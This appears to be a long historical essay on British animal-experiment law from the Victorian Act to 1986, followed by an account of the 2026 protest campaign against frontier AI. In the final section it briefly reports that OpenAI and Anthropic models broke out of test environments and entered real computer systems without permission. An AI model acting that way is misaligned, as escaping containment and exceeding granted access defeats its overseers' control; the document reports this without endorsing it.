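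The Association published pamphlets for the public from 1882 to 1885 and then largely stopped. Hamilton sees this as a choice to concentrate on the only laymen who mattered, the ministers and officials in charge of the Act. Lobbying the Home Office was also cheaper than printing, and *Darwin's Revision* suggests that the money had run out, since only about £100 remained by early 1888.

### Did licences rise a hundredfold?

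The official returns do not support Hamilton's claim that under this arrangement licences "increased one-hundred fold in a twenty-year period". The table combines counts of licence holders from *Law and the Laboratory*, Paget and *Experiments on Living Animals* (1909) with yearly totals of experiments from Hansard (1978).

| Year | Licence holders | Experiments | Experiments per licence holder |
|---|---|---|---|
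| 1888 | 75 | 1,069 | 14 |
| 1890 | 110 | 2,102 | 19 |
| 1902 | 319 | 14,906 | 47 |
| 1908 | 453 | 88,634 | 196 |

The number of licence holders rose about sixfold between 1888 and 1908. Hamilton's hundredfold rise would require Britain to have started with only four or five. Hamilton may have meant the number of experiments, which rose 83-fold over the same period, the steepest twenty-year rise before the First World War. The number of experiments first passed a hundred times its 1883 level in 1907.

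Most of the growth came from bacteriology, which barely existed when Parliament passed the Act. Paget explains that the law made no provision for injecting animals with germs. Officials decided that such an experiment lasted until the animal recovered or died, so it counted as an experiment without anaesthetic even if the animal never fell ill. In 1902, injections and similar procedures made up 12,776 of the 14,906 experiments. Public bodies asked for thousands of them, for instance to test milk for tuberculosis.

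By 1908 this group had grown nearly sevenfold, to 85,783. Experiments under anaesthetic, which included all serious operations, rose by only about a third, from 2,130 to 2,851. The Association made licences easier to get, but it did not create the demand for bacteriology. The number of experiments only doubled in the first five years of the arrangement.

All these totals depend on the scientists' honesty. In 1897 a Home Office minister confirmed in Hansard that the licence holders supplied the figures themselves, though he said there was a check on them.

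### The Brown Dog affair

In 1902 two Swedish campaigners, Lizzy Lind af Hageby and Leisa Schartau, enrolled at the London School of Medicine for Women to get enough medical training to challenge scientists on scientific grounds. The school did not allow vivisection, but its students could attend classes elsewhere, and the two women watched about fifty experiments on live animals at King's College and University College.

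On 2 February 1903 they saw William Bayliss, a physiologist at University College, experiment on a brown terrier in front of about sixty students. His colleague Ernest Starling had operated on the dog's pancreas two months earlier, and had reopened its abdomen that day to see the result. Bayliss cut into its neck and electrically stimulated the nerves of its salivary glands to try to show that the pressure of saliva does not depend on blood pressure. He gave up after half an hour, and a student then killed the dog.

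The women wrote in their diary that the dog had struggled and that they had smelled no anaesthetic. Bayliss said he had given it morphine, and then a mixture of alcohol, chloroform and ether through a tube in its windpipe. The women showed the diary to Stephen Coleridge, the secretary of the National Anti-Vivisection Society, as Cobbe's old society was now called. Coleridge thought a prosecution under the Act was pointless, so at a public meeting of more than 2,000 people he accused Bayliss of torture. Bayliss sued him for libel.

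The trial in November 1903 lasted four days. Other students testified that the dog had seemed unconscious, and the jury took 25 minutes to find for Bayliss. Coleridge had to pay £5,000 in damages and costs, but readers of the *Daily News* raised £5,700 for him within four months. Starling admitted in court that he had broken the law by using the dog twice, and said he had done it to spare a second dog. It took two hostile students and a libel action to reveal the violation, although Starling ran the busiest physiology laboratory in London.

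In September 1906 campaigners put up a statue of the dog in Battersea, a working-class part of London. The inscription said the dog had been "Done to Death in the Laboratories of University College". Medical students attacked the statue with a hammer in November 1907. On 10 December about a hundred of them tried to pull it down, and hundreds more fought the police in Trafalgar Square. Guarding the statue cost £700 a year. In March 1910 a new council sent four workmen and 120 policemen to remove it before dawn, although 20,000 people had signed a petition to keep it.

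### The second Royal Commission

The government appointed the second Royal Commission on vivisection on 17 September 1906, two days after the unveiling of the statue and more than a year before the riots. Hamilton mistakenly attributes the commission to the riots and dates it to 1912 or 1913. Bates, following the historian E. M. Tansey, credits the campaigners' persistence. The libel trial, which newspapers reported widely, probably helped.

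Scientists feared that the commission would tighten the rules, and in January 1908 a group led by physiologists at University College founded the Research Defence Society. Paget became its secretary. The society gained more than a thousand members within months, and its vice-presidents included Rudyard Kipling and Edward Elgar. Unlike the Association, it set out to win over the general public.

At first it debated campaigners in front of audiences, who then voted. It won in Winchester and Bow but lost in Bath and Oxford, and soon stopped accepting invitations. Other tactics worked better. It persuaded railway bookstalls to stop selling the campaigners' pamphlets and the Post Office to refuse their advertisements. It also sent men with sandwich boards to stand outside the campaigners' shop in Piccadilly, which closed after a year.

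The commission heard evidence for eighteen months and then took four years to agree on a report, partly because two of its ten members died. The government presented the final report to the Commons on 5 March 1912 (Hansard, 1912). The commission found that experiments on animals were morally justifiable if the law provided adequate safeguards and officials applied them faithfully. It also found that Lind af Hageby and several other witnesses had misunderstood or misdescribed the experiments they complained of.

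A supporter of experiments summarised the recommendations in The Spectator (1912):

- Great Britain should have four full-time inspectors instead of two.
- The Home Office should restrict the use of curare further.
- Experimenters should have to kill an animal that was in obvious suffering, or likely to remain in severe pain, even if they did not yet have their result.
- A different body should advise the Home Secretary on licences.

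The rule on suffering was stricter than the 1876 Act, which let certificate holders wait for their result. None of the changes needed a new law, and in February 1913 the Home Secretary told the Commons that he could carry out nearly all of them (Hansard, 1913). He was appointing two more inspectors, both doctors, and would choose a new advisory body with help from the Royal Society and the Royal Colleges of Physicians and Surgeons. He promised to publish its members' names. The Association's private role thus ended after thirty years.

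The campaigners could testify at length but had less influence on the commission's verdict. The Spectator's contributor pointed out that opponents of experiments had supplied eighteen witnesses, one of whom gave evidence for three and a half days. Bates nevertheless calls the outcome a foregone conclusion because several experimenters sat on the commission, while the government rejected the campaigners' candidate, Walter Hadwen, as biased.

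### What the turn to abolition cost the campaign

According to Hamilton, the Ferrier case persuaded much of the movement to follow Cobbe in giving up on regulation, because it seemed to prove that the law was unworkable and that physiologists could not be trusted. This conclusion was reasonable given the campaigners' experience, but it left them with little to offer the officials who ran the Act. The abolition bill of 1883 had no chance of passing because the government opposed it.

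Abolitionism also made it easier for ministers to dismiss moderate proposals. In 1893 the MP Amelius Lockwood complained that the senior inspector, George Poore, worked at a hospital alongside men who did vivisection. He suggested consulting the RSPCA about future appointments. Most RSPCA members accepted that medicine needed animal experiments, but the Home Secretary, Herbert Asquith, replied that if he had to agree with the "Anti-Vivisection Societies" there would be no inspector at all.

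The formal split of 1898 came too late to explain how scientists gained their influence, because the Association had by then been vetting applications for fifteen years. The split did more harm later. *The Third Report of the Royal Commission on Vivisection* (1907), an article in the medical press, observed that the hostile witnesses relied on two different arguments, and labelled one group extremists. Bates thinks this disunity made the Research Defence Society's task easier.

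The movement was divided but still forced the government to hold an inquiry. It did this partly by publicising the official totals, which experimenters preferred not to advertise.

### Had scientists captured the Act?

The evidence that the Association captured licensing is strong. It existed to promote animal research, its members judged their friends' applications and sometimes their own, and it prevailed over the government's inspector in the case of the dogs. *Darwin's Revision* concludes that the Act had become "a dead letter".

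*Law and the Laboratory* finds signs of capture among the inspectors too. They were all medical men, and Poore told his assistant, James Russell, that he "was not expected to act as a detective". In 1894 Russell reported that two rabbits without thyroid glands were "well and lively". Their owner, the physiologist George Murray, later described a rabbit that was probably one of the two. It had become dull, eaten much less, lost hair and finally bled from the womb, and was then killed. Russell later said that loss of appetite was the best sign of suffering in an animal.

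Yet the same study argues that the Act did constrain experimenters. In January 1895 Poore found a cat with a surgical opening into its stomach. The cat purred and rubbed against his hand, but the experimenter, Fenwick, lacked the right certificates, and the Home Secretary revoked his licence. Poore also reported Charles Sherrington, a future Nobel laureate, for experimenting on cats without the proper certificate. The Home Office made Sherrington wait an extra month for his next certificates. In 1884 it had refused a certificate even to Yeo, who had helped to set up the Association.

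These cases show that the Home Office could say no to eminent men, although Fenwick's and Sherrington's offences concerned permits rather than animals' pain. The inspectors affected how animals lived more directly. In 1899 Russell refused to approve new animal houses at Glasgow and St Andrews because of defects such as poor ventilation, and both universities had to change their plans.

Defenders of the Association could also argue that no Home Secretary could judge physiology without expert help. Playfair had warned Darwin in 1875 that it would be impossible to explain the likely value of particular experiments to "the unscientific". Before the Association existed, scientists complained of arbitrary delays and wanted to reduce the Act to little more than a register. Afterwards they had reasons to accept the Act. They still called it a heavy burden in public, which helped them argue that the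 campaigners had already won enough. By 1901 the drug manufacturer Henry Wellcome was asking the Home Office to register his laboratories, partly because registration had become a mark of serious research.

The scientists' role therefore plausibly helped to keep the Act in force, though nobody can know whether it would have survived without them. But the need for expert advice did not justify taking it in secret from a lobby. The 1913 reform dealt with the secrecy but still let the minister and the scientific establishment choose the advisers. Kirk and Myelnikov explain in *Governance, expertise, and the 'culture of care'* that responsibility under the Act lay with a single community of scientists who shared much the same expertise. Animal welfare specialists gained a more equal part only in the later twentieth century.

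## How moderate reformers and scientists agreed on the 1986 Act

After the reforms of 1913, the Victorian Act stayed in force for another 73 years. Scientists who cared about animals had been working on gentler methods since the 1920s, and in 1965 an official committee recommended modernising the law. But no government introduced a bill until campaigners turned animal experiments into a political problem in the 1970s. Ministers then settled the new law with scientists and moderate reformers, and refused to negotiate with abolitionists.

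### The quiet route to reform

In 1926 Charles Hume, the secretary of a society that promoted the use of science to improve public life, founded the University of London Animal Welfare Society, which later became the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare (UFAW). According to *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics*, it aimed to tackle animals' problems scientifically, "with a maximum of sympathy but a minimum of sentimentality". Hume believed that many scientists and vets wanted to help animals but feared being associated with anti-vivisectionists. UFAW therefore avoided emotional appeals to the public and worked with experts on practical problems such as traps, poisons and slaughter. It did not object to killing animals painlessly.

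At first UFAW stayed away from laboratories. Kirk (2017), in *Recovering The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, explains that anti-vivisectionists and scientists each thought the new society was allied with the other side and attacked it. It survived only by refusing to take a position on experiments. Its opportunity came in 1942, when British scientists were complaining that they could not get enough healthy animals because commercial breeders cared more about the pet and fur trades. UFAW argued that better care would produce the reliable animals that science needed. It published a handbook for the people who looked after laboratory animals, which researchers could welcome because it made few demands on their work.

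In 1954 Hume commissioned a study of the experiments themselves from William Russell, a zoologist, and Rex Burch, a biologist. Burch surveyed British laboratories while Russell did most of the writing. One draft criticized experimenters as slow to accept the evidence and called the laboratory "the last stronghold of resistance". Hume warned Russell that readers would ask what right an animal welfare society had to tell them how to do their jobs. The finished book, *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), stated in capital letters that it implied no ethical criticism of anyone who used a particular procedure.

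### The three Rs

Russell and Burch argued that humane treatment makes experiments more reliable, partly because distress changes an animal's body and so can change the results. They proposed three ways to make experiments more humane:

- **Replacement** means using material that cannot feel in place of conscious, living vertebrates. For example, a toxicologist might test a chemical on cells in a dish instead of in a rabbit's eye. Russell and Burch also counted work on tissue from a painlessly killed animal as a form of replacement.
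- **Reduction** means using fewer animals to get the same amount of information with the same precision. Mice that are genetically alike and live in the same conditions respond more uniformly to a drug, so a researcher needs fewer of them to detect its effect.
- **Refinement** means making procedures less painful or distressing for the animals that scientists still use. A researcher who has to implant a device in a rat can operate under anaesthetic and give pain relief afterwards.

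Some of the ideas they agreed on were old. *The 3Rs and Humane Experimental Technique* points out that the physiologist Marshall Hall told his colleagues in 1831 not to experiment where observation would do, and to cause as little suffering as possible.

The book made little impression. *The principle of the 3Rs between aspiration and reality* cites a reviewer in a veterinary journal who suggested leaving the book on the shelf and consulting it occasionally to answer anti-vivisectionists. Kirk blames its difficult style, which mixed laboratory advice with psychoanalysis and a theory of the authoritarian personality. Even Hume struggled to follow it. It was also so tactful that a reader could easily take it as approval of what laboratories were already doing, and no one was obliged to adopt its advice.

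### The Littlewood Committee

The RSPCA took a more public approach, beginning a campaign in 1959 to change how the Home Office administered the 1876 Act. In 1961 it asked the Home Secretary to allow painful experiments only for clearly worthwhile purposes, to appoint more inspectors, and to put animal welfare societies on his advisory committee. In 1963 the government set up an inquiry under the lawyer Sir Sydney Littlewood.

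The committee reported in 1965. It found the Act "generally effective" but out of date, Home Office minister Mark Carlisle told the Commons (Hansard, 1971). It found little needless repetition of experiments, no serious waste of animals and no reason for general suspicion of scientists. It mostly criticised the administration. When the inquiry began, six inspectors were responsible for 5,932 active licence holders, nearly a thousand each, and licences took too long to arrive. The Act's controls also suited surgery better than other procedures that could cause severe pain.

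The committee made 83 recommendations, 48 of which needed legislation. It wanted stricter control as the risk of pain increased, but it did not try to limit the number of experiments. It rejected the RSPCA's proposal to ban experiments without an immediate practical use, because nobody could predict what a discovery might lead to. It also decided against banning research on self-imposed risks such as smoking and cosmetics, partly because it thought a discovery in cosmetic science might help medicine. Many campaigners who later called on ministers to "Implement Littlewood" wrongly believed this would reduce the use of animals.

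Ministers put off legislation for years, and in 1971 Carlisle said that the government had not yet made up its mind. By then the number of inspectors had risen to 13, eight fewer than the committee's minimum, while experiments had increased from 4.49 million in 1964 to 5.4 million in 1969. Officials could carry out some of the committee's 83 recommendations without a new law, and by 1979 they had adopted 23 at least in part, according to a list published by the UK Parliament. Ministers had little to gain from reopening the subject, because scientists and welfare groups disagreed about the details and only 85 private individuals had written to the committee.

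### How campaigners forced the issue

The historian Dmitriy Myelnikov used newly opened government files to trace the origins of the 1986 Act. In *Researching animal research* (2024), he concludes that many scientists accepted that the law needed updating, but that the pressure to change it came largely from outside science.

In 1971 a circle of young thinkers now known as the Oxford Group published a collection of essays against the mistreatment of animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder, a member of the group, coined the word "speciesism", by analogy with racism, for prejudice against other species. In 1975 he published *Victims of Science*, about animals in research, and the philosopher Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*.

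That January the *Sunday People* had printed photographs of beagles held in restraints and made to inhale smoke. The reporter Mary Beith had taken them while working undercover as an employee of the chemical company ICI, at a laboratory that Ryder had suggested. ICI was trying to develop a safer cigarette. Myelnikov attributes the uproar to the experiments' trivial purpose, the appeal of dogs, and the lack of gore, which let newspapers print the pictures freely.

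Douglas Houghton, a veteran Labour politician in the House of Lords, turned campaigners' attention from backbench MPs to ministers. In February 1977 his group sought three changes from the Labour Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, in a memorandum that Houghton had drawn up with the surgeon Lord Platt. They wanted a larger advisory committee, tighter conditions on pain and more use of alternatives to animals. The government could make all these changes under the existing Act. The group became the Committee for the Reform of Animal Experimentation (CRAE), led by the campaigner Clive Hollands. Anti-vivisection societies joined the wider effort to "Put Animals into Politics", and Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberals all promised reform in their manifestos for the 1979 election.

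Rival bills then reached Parliament, as in 1875. Lord Halsbury's bill reflected the views of the Research Defence Society and other research groups, while the RSPCA contributed to the MP Peter Fry's bill. Both would have tightened licensing, given inspectors more power and required experimenters to kill animals in severe pain. Fry's would also have restricted animal testing to medical purposes and graded licences by the amount of pain experiments caused. Neither passed, but Margaret Thatcher's new Conservative government promised its own bill. The European Commission was meanwhile preparing minimum standards for its member states, which gave ministers another reason to act.

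### The alliance and its demands

The Home Office now had to choose whom to negotiate with. CRAE improved its chances by allying with two organisations that had scientific standing.

The first was the Fund for the Replacement of Animals in Medical Experiments (FRAME), a charity founded in 1969 to promote alternatives among researchers. In 1971 it had opposed making alternatives compulsory because it expected to achieve more by giving scientists information. The toxicologist Michael Balls, who became chairman of its trustees in 1981, was its main link with CRAE. The British Veterinary Association (BVA) joined in 1982. It accepted that animal experiments were necessary but wanted tighter control of pain, and some of its members were specialists in laboratory animals. The three told the press that they stood for animal welfare rather than animal rights or animal liberation.

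The government published its proposals in 1983 and revised them in 1985. The table, based on Myelnikov's account, compares the alliance's main aims with what the Home Office eventually did.

| Subject | What the alliance wanted | What the Home Office did |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | Allow it only for important medical research | Put no levels of pain in the Act, but agreed to weigh pain against benefit for each project |
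| Veterinary care | Involve vets directly in laboratories | Gave vets a formal role |
| Outside advice | Strengthen the advisory committee | Created the Animal Procedures Committee by law, with welfare advocates among its members |
| Alternatives to animals | Promote and fund them | Set up a small fund, which did not last |
| Using an animal again after anaesthesia | CRAE opposed it; FRAME and the BVA would have allowed some | Gave up its plan to relax the ban, with rare exceptions |

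Reformers and scientists argued longest about pain. Several scientists insisted that the law must allow severe pain in principle, because officials could not know in advance how important a piece of research would be. Sir Andrew Huxley, the president of the Royal Society, objected to putting phrases such as "substantial pain" into an Act. He pointed out that nobody had found a substance in the blood that could be used to measure distress, so the law could not set a limit for it.

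The alliance answered with the work of Patrick Wall, a neuroscientist who edited the journal *Pain*. His test counted an animal as being in pain if it behaved abnormally and the behaviour stopped under treatments that relieve pain in people. An observer could apply the test without measuring anything in the blood. But it did not determine how much pain a given discovery would justify, which was the question that divided the two sides.

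The compromise came from the inspectors. The Chief Inspector told colleagues that his staff already weighed pain against benefit informally when considering experiments. The 1876 Act had not required this comparison, now known as the harm-benefit test, but the Home Office agreed to make it a regular part of assessing each project. In 1990 the Home Office published guidance that classed procedures as mild, moderate or severe.

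The dispute over using animals twice shows how much influence CRAE had. The old law banned re-use after anaesthesia, the rule Ernest Starling had broken with the brown dog in 1903. The Home Office wanted to permit it for some animals that had fully recovered. FRAME and the BVA saw that this could reduce the number of dogs, cats and primates in laboratories, but CRAE feared abuse and thought the public would see it as a loss of protection. In January 1986 Houghton asked the Lords to leave the ban alone "however irrational it may be", because a row would endanger agreement on the whole bill. The government gave way and kept the ban, which may have led to the deaths of a few more animals.

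### Why the government finally acted

Thatcher's ministers had other priorities and did not want publicity about animal experiments. Some officials saw no great need for change either. Nigel Johnson, who coordinated the drafting, thought the existing system worked well.

In June 1984 the Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, asked the Cabinet for a place in the legislative timetable. He reported that his ministers were getting more than 150 letters a month from MPs about animal experiments, and had received 4,000 from the public in a year. He warned that the agreement with moderate welfare groups would "slip away" if the government delayed. The Cabinet turned him down. The Home Office tried again in February 1985, this time successfully. It told Thatcher that a new law would "clip the wings" of violent anti-vivisectionists by isolating them from moderate opinion.

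Both the moderates and the anti-vivisection societies contributed to the outcome. The moderates gave ministers proposals they could accept. The societies organised letter-writing, so some of the mail that Brittan used to persuade his colleagues probably came from people his officials would not consult. Without the letters, the Home Office might have shelved the alliance's proposals, as it had Littlewood's.

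In the Commons in February 1986, Brittan's successor, Douglas Hurd, said he wanted a law "sufficiently acceptable to endure" (Hansard, 1986). The bill passed easily and became the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act on 20 May. Sir Robin Ibbs, a director of ICI, which had run the smoking experiments on beagles, told Hurd that it was much more rigorous than the old law but "still workable". The Act has lasted so far, and ministers were amending it forty years later (Hansard, *Draft Animal (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026).

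### What the excluded groups lost and gained

According to the introduction to *Researching animal research*, the people who wrote the Act shut others out of drafting it, but the Act still reduced the authority of scientists.

The evidence for the exclusion is direct. Geoffrey de Deney, the senior official in charge, wrote in March 1983 that nothing the government could responsibly say would satisfy people who thought animal experiments morally wrong. He wanted to address "people with an open mind". Four societies, including the National Anti-Vivisection Society and the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, campaigned against the proposals and got little response from the Home Office. After the Act passed, an MP asked the minister responsible, David Mellor, to name the animal rights organisations that had supported it. Mellor named none in his answer, recorded in Hansard (1986),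 and referred instead to "leading animal welfare bodies" and vets.

The four societies were not demanding immediate abolition. They wanted the government to ban these kinds of work:

- tests of cosmetics
- the LD50 test, which finds the dose of a substance that kills half the animals in a group
- the Draize test, which measures how badly a substance irritates the eye
- military experiments
- invasive psychological research

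The Act banned none of them. Officials had excluded the societies because of their ultimate aim, although at least some of their members were willing to negotiate. Ryder, who had done much to start the campaign, resigned from an RSPCA committee in protest at the bill. He called the people behind it a "conspiracy of vets, vivisectors and Tories".

Dan Lyons, a political scientist and anti-vivisection campaigner, concludes that a closed circle favourable to animal research offered minor reforms to avoid major ones. Myelnikov agrees that the Home Office deliberately marginalised abolitionists, but rejects Lyons's view that CRAE and its partners were also marginal to the process. The outcome on re-use supports Myelnikov. Lyons's argument about the limits of the reform is stronger, since no one in the negotiations was asking for experiments to end.

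Even so, the Act answered some of the campaigners' complaints. A petition in Hansard (1979) had asked the government to allow only animals bred for research and to control every scientific procedure that used animals. The Act extended control to breeders and suppliers, and covered a wider range of work than the old law's "experiments". Scientists now had to justify each project as well as hold a personal licence. The petitioners had less success with their requests to end secrecy and to control commercial testing much more tightly.

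Other concessions came later through the Animal Procedures Committee, whose early members included Hollands, Balls and two people from the RSPCA. The committee played an important part in the 1998 ban on testing cosmetics on animals, which the excluded societies had demanded more than a decade earlier. It also made the three Rs a mainstream part of regulation.

Historians and scientists disagree about how large a part the three Rs played in the original Act. Smith and colleagues write that it introduced them and Friese and colleagues write that it required them, but Myelnikov found them marginal to its design. The original Act required applicants to consider methods that used no protected animals, which is the idea of replacement, but it did not set out the three Rs as a principle. Myelnikov's account also fits what happened to the fund for alternatives. Scientific reviewers thought poorly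 of the applications, and the Home Office took the unspent money back into its general budget.

Many campaigners were still dissatisfied. In the motion *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, the MP Ron Davies (1990) complained that the law did not protect laboratory animals adequately and called for an end to licences for LD50, Draize and cosmetic tests. Attacks on laboratories increased after the Act passed and continued through the 1990s, so the government had not pacified the most militant activists. Ryder, however, had softened by 1996 and thought the Act had achieved some of what he wanted.

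### Animal welfare as an expertise of its own

In 1876, James Holt doubted that any inspector could be both independent of physiologists and competent to judge them. The 1986 Act partly solved this problem by relying on people who understood laboratory animals but did not experiment on them for a living.

Kirk and Myelnikov argue that animal welfare had by then become a recognised form of expertise, so scientists no longer held sole responsibility for animal research. UFAW had helped by treating welfare as something scientists could study and improve. Animal technicians formed an institute in 1950, and laboratory animal vets founded an association in 1963. The Victorian law had mentioned neither profession, but the 1986 Act gave both prominent roles in weighing the needs of science against those of the animals, as *Regulating for a Culture of Care* explains.

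This changed the kind of objection scientists had to answer. When an anti-vivisectionist said a rat was suffering, the experimenter was likely to dismiss the claim as ignorance or sentiment, but a vet could make it on professional grounds without questioning whether the research should happen. The vets David Morton and Peter Griffiths published guidelines in 1985 for recognising pain and distress in laboratory animals, and the Home Office drew on such work for its code of practice. The guidance was especially useful for rats and mice, which most ordinary vets rarely treated.

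Other factors besides the rise of welfare expertise probably helped reduce scientists' independence. Thatcher's government distrusted self-regulating professions in general, and scientists who studied human embryos faced new outside scrutiny in the same period. The new experts also did not take control. Scientists still made up most of the Animal Procedures Committee, and a vet who objected to a painful experiment often worked for the institution that wanted to do it.

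## The campaign against frontier AI and the laws passed so far

Two people took part in PauseAI UK's first protest, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In September 2026, tens of thousands joined the campaign within days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). California and New York had already passed laws on frontier AI by then, so most of the campaign's growth came too late to explain them.

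### What the campaigners want

Campaigners disagree about how much AI research should stop, for how long and on whose orders. PauseAI wants to halt the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, until effective regulation is in place, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched the American organisation Irreplaceable in August 2026. It wants a freeze that would give the public and Congress time to set rules, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The British group Pull The Plug asks for democratic oversight and regulation in its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*.

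| Campaigner | Main demand | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pull The Plug | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI | Marches |
| PauseAI | A halt to general AI until effective regulation exists | Marches, leaflets and media work |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze on development while Congress sets rules | Petition and national walkout |
| Public Citizen and other nonprofits | A court order against further development of the most advanced models | Lawsuit |
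| Elliot Callender, an individual protester | An end to AI research, development and training, preferably by treaty | Hunger strike |

PauseAI and Irreplaceable want frontier AI research to stop now but would let it restart under rules they trusted, so they are neither strict abolitionists nor ordinary reformers. A government that wanted to satisfy them would therefore have to find out what regulation they would accept as effective.

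The coalition is also broad. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race among its partners. It blames AI companies for lost jobs, surveillance, climate damage and the risk of extinction. This breadth gives the campaign more potential supporters than Cobbe's had, but a law that satisfied people who fear extinction might do nothing for a nurse worried about her job or a town that does not want a data centre.

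### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

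According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not decide alone whether to carry on.

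He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned a stake in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared that it would have to later. His testimony is good evidence of what some insiders believe and of the pressures on them, but he reported no specific misconduct.

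Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, publicly agreed with Coxon within a day. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

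Hubinger called the figure a personal estimate, and nobody can check it against past cases. The estimate also changed as it spread. Foot wrote of a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", which combines Hubinger's number, for a period running to about 2036, with Coxon's earlier date.

Other employees spoke out. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who had been at OpenAI for five years, wrote on 10 September that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

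These warnings came after OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. The disclosures came that summer, about a week apart, so people who read Coxon's posts in September could connect a prediction with recent events.

### The walkout, the marches and the hunger strike

The protests that reporters counted were small. About two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco nine days after Coxon resigned (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October, Irreplaceable held its "Freeze AI Now" walkout, with rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens of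 students at SUNY Purchase.

Irreplaceable compared its walkout to the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to Central Park in June 1982. The walkout drew far fewer, but turnout is a poor guide to opinion. In October an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and a poll for the AI policy publication Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. People can want slower development without supporting a complete freeze or caring enough about either to march.

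In London, PauseAI supporters marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November to demand a pause and international regulation. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (CiudadCCS) reports that most were young. Two weeks later, Pull The Plug and the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion led a march behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that these marchers also wanted to stop the expansion of data centres.

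AI researchers and local people protested at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading, according to *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026). Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike there. He wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and each new version is better at making the next.

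Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) sets them out, and half concern things that a company or government could do:

- Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- It could halt all AI research, development and training, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
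- Governments could ratify a treaty that halted the work.
- California or the federal government could use executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement within the country.

The remaining conditions for ending Callender's fast included a decline in his health beyond limits he had set. The warning label was the easiest demand to meet, and Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day.

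Pho notes that AI safety advocates are less willing to take drastic measures than their warnings of urgent danger would suggest. Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco area, is an exception. Its members faced a criminal trial for repeated protests at OpenAI. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that police rearrested one of them, Guido Reichstadter, for allegedly defying a court order to stay away. Reichstadter had also held a hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025.

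There has also been violence. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old male suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters about an hour later (Nolan, 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*). In the 1980s the Home Office argued that violence by some anti-vivisectionists was a reason to pass a law that would win over the moderates. An American government could draw the same conclusion from the firebombing, or use it to discredit peaceful campaigners.

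### The lawsuit of November 12

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), which also quotes the companies' leaders on the threat their technology poses to humanity.

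The plaintiffs are applying a general law to research its drafters did not have in mind, as the RSPCA did in its failed prosecution of Eugene Magnan. That failure helped the case for a law specific to animal experiments. A defeat in San Francisco might likewise help the case for a law specific to AI, though this is only an analogy.

The lawsuit also gives executives a reason to be careful about what they say, because a warning about extinction could be used as evidence against their company. Company lawyers may advise silence, and the public would lose one of its main sources of information about the risk.

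### How developers and critics replied

Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press when Coxon resigned, but their leaders soon conceded part of the argument. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. Two days later Altman said losing control of the future to AI was one of two outcomes the world had to avoid. When Robinson left, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

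None of this amounted to accepting a freeze. Anthropic had said before the resignation that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", which leaves the company to decide when they conflict. By December, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were calling for standards to keep people in control.

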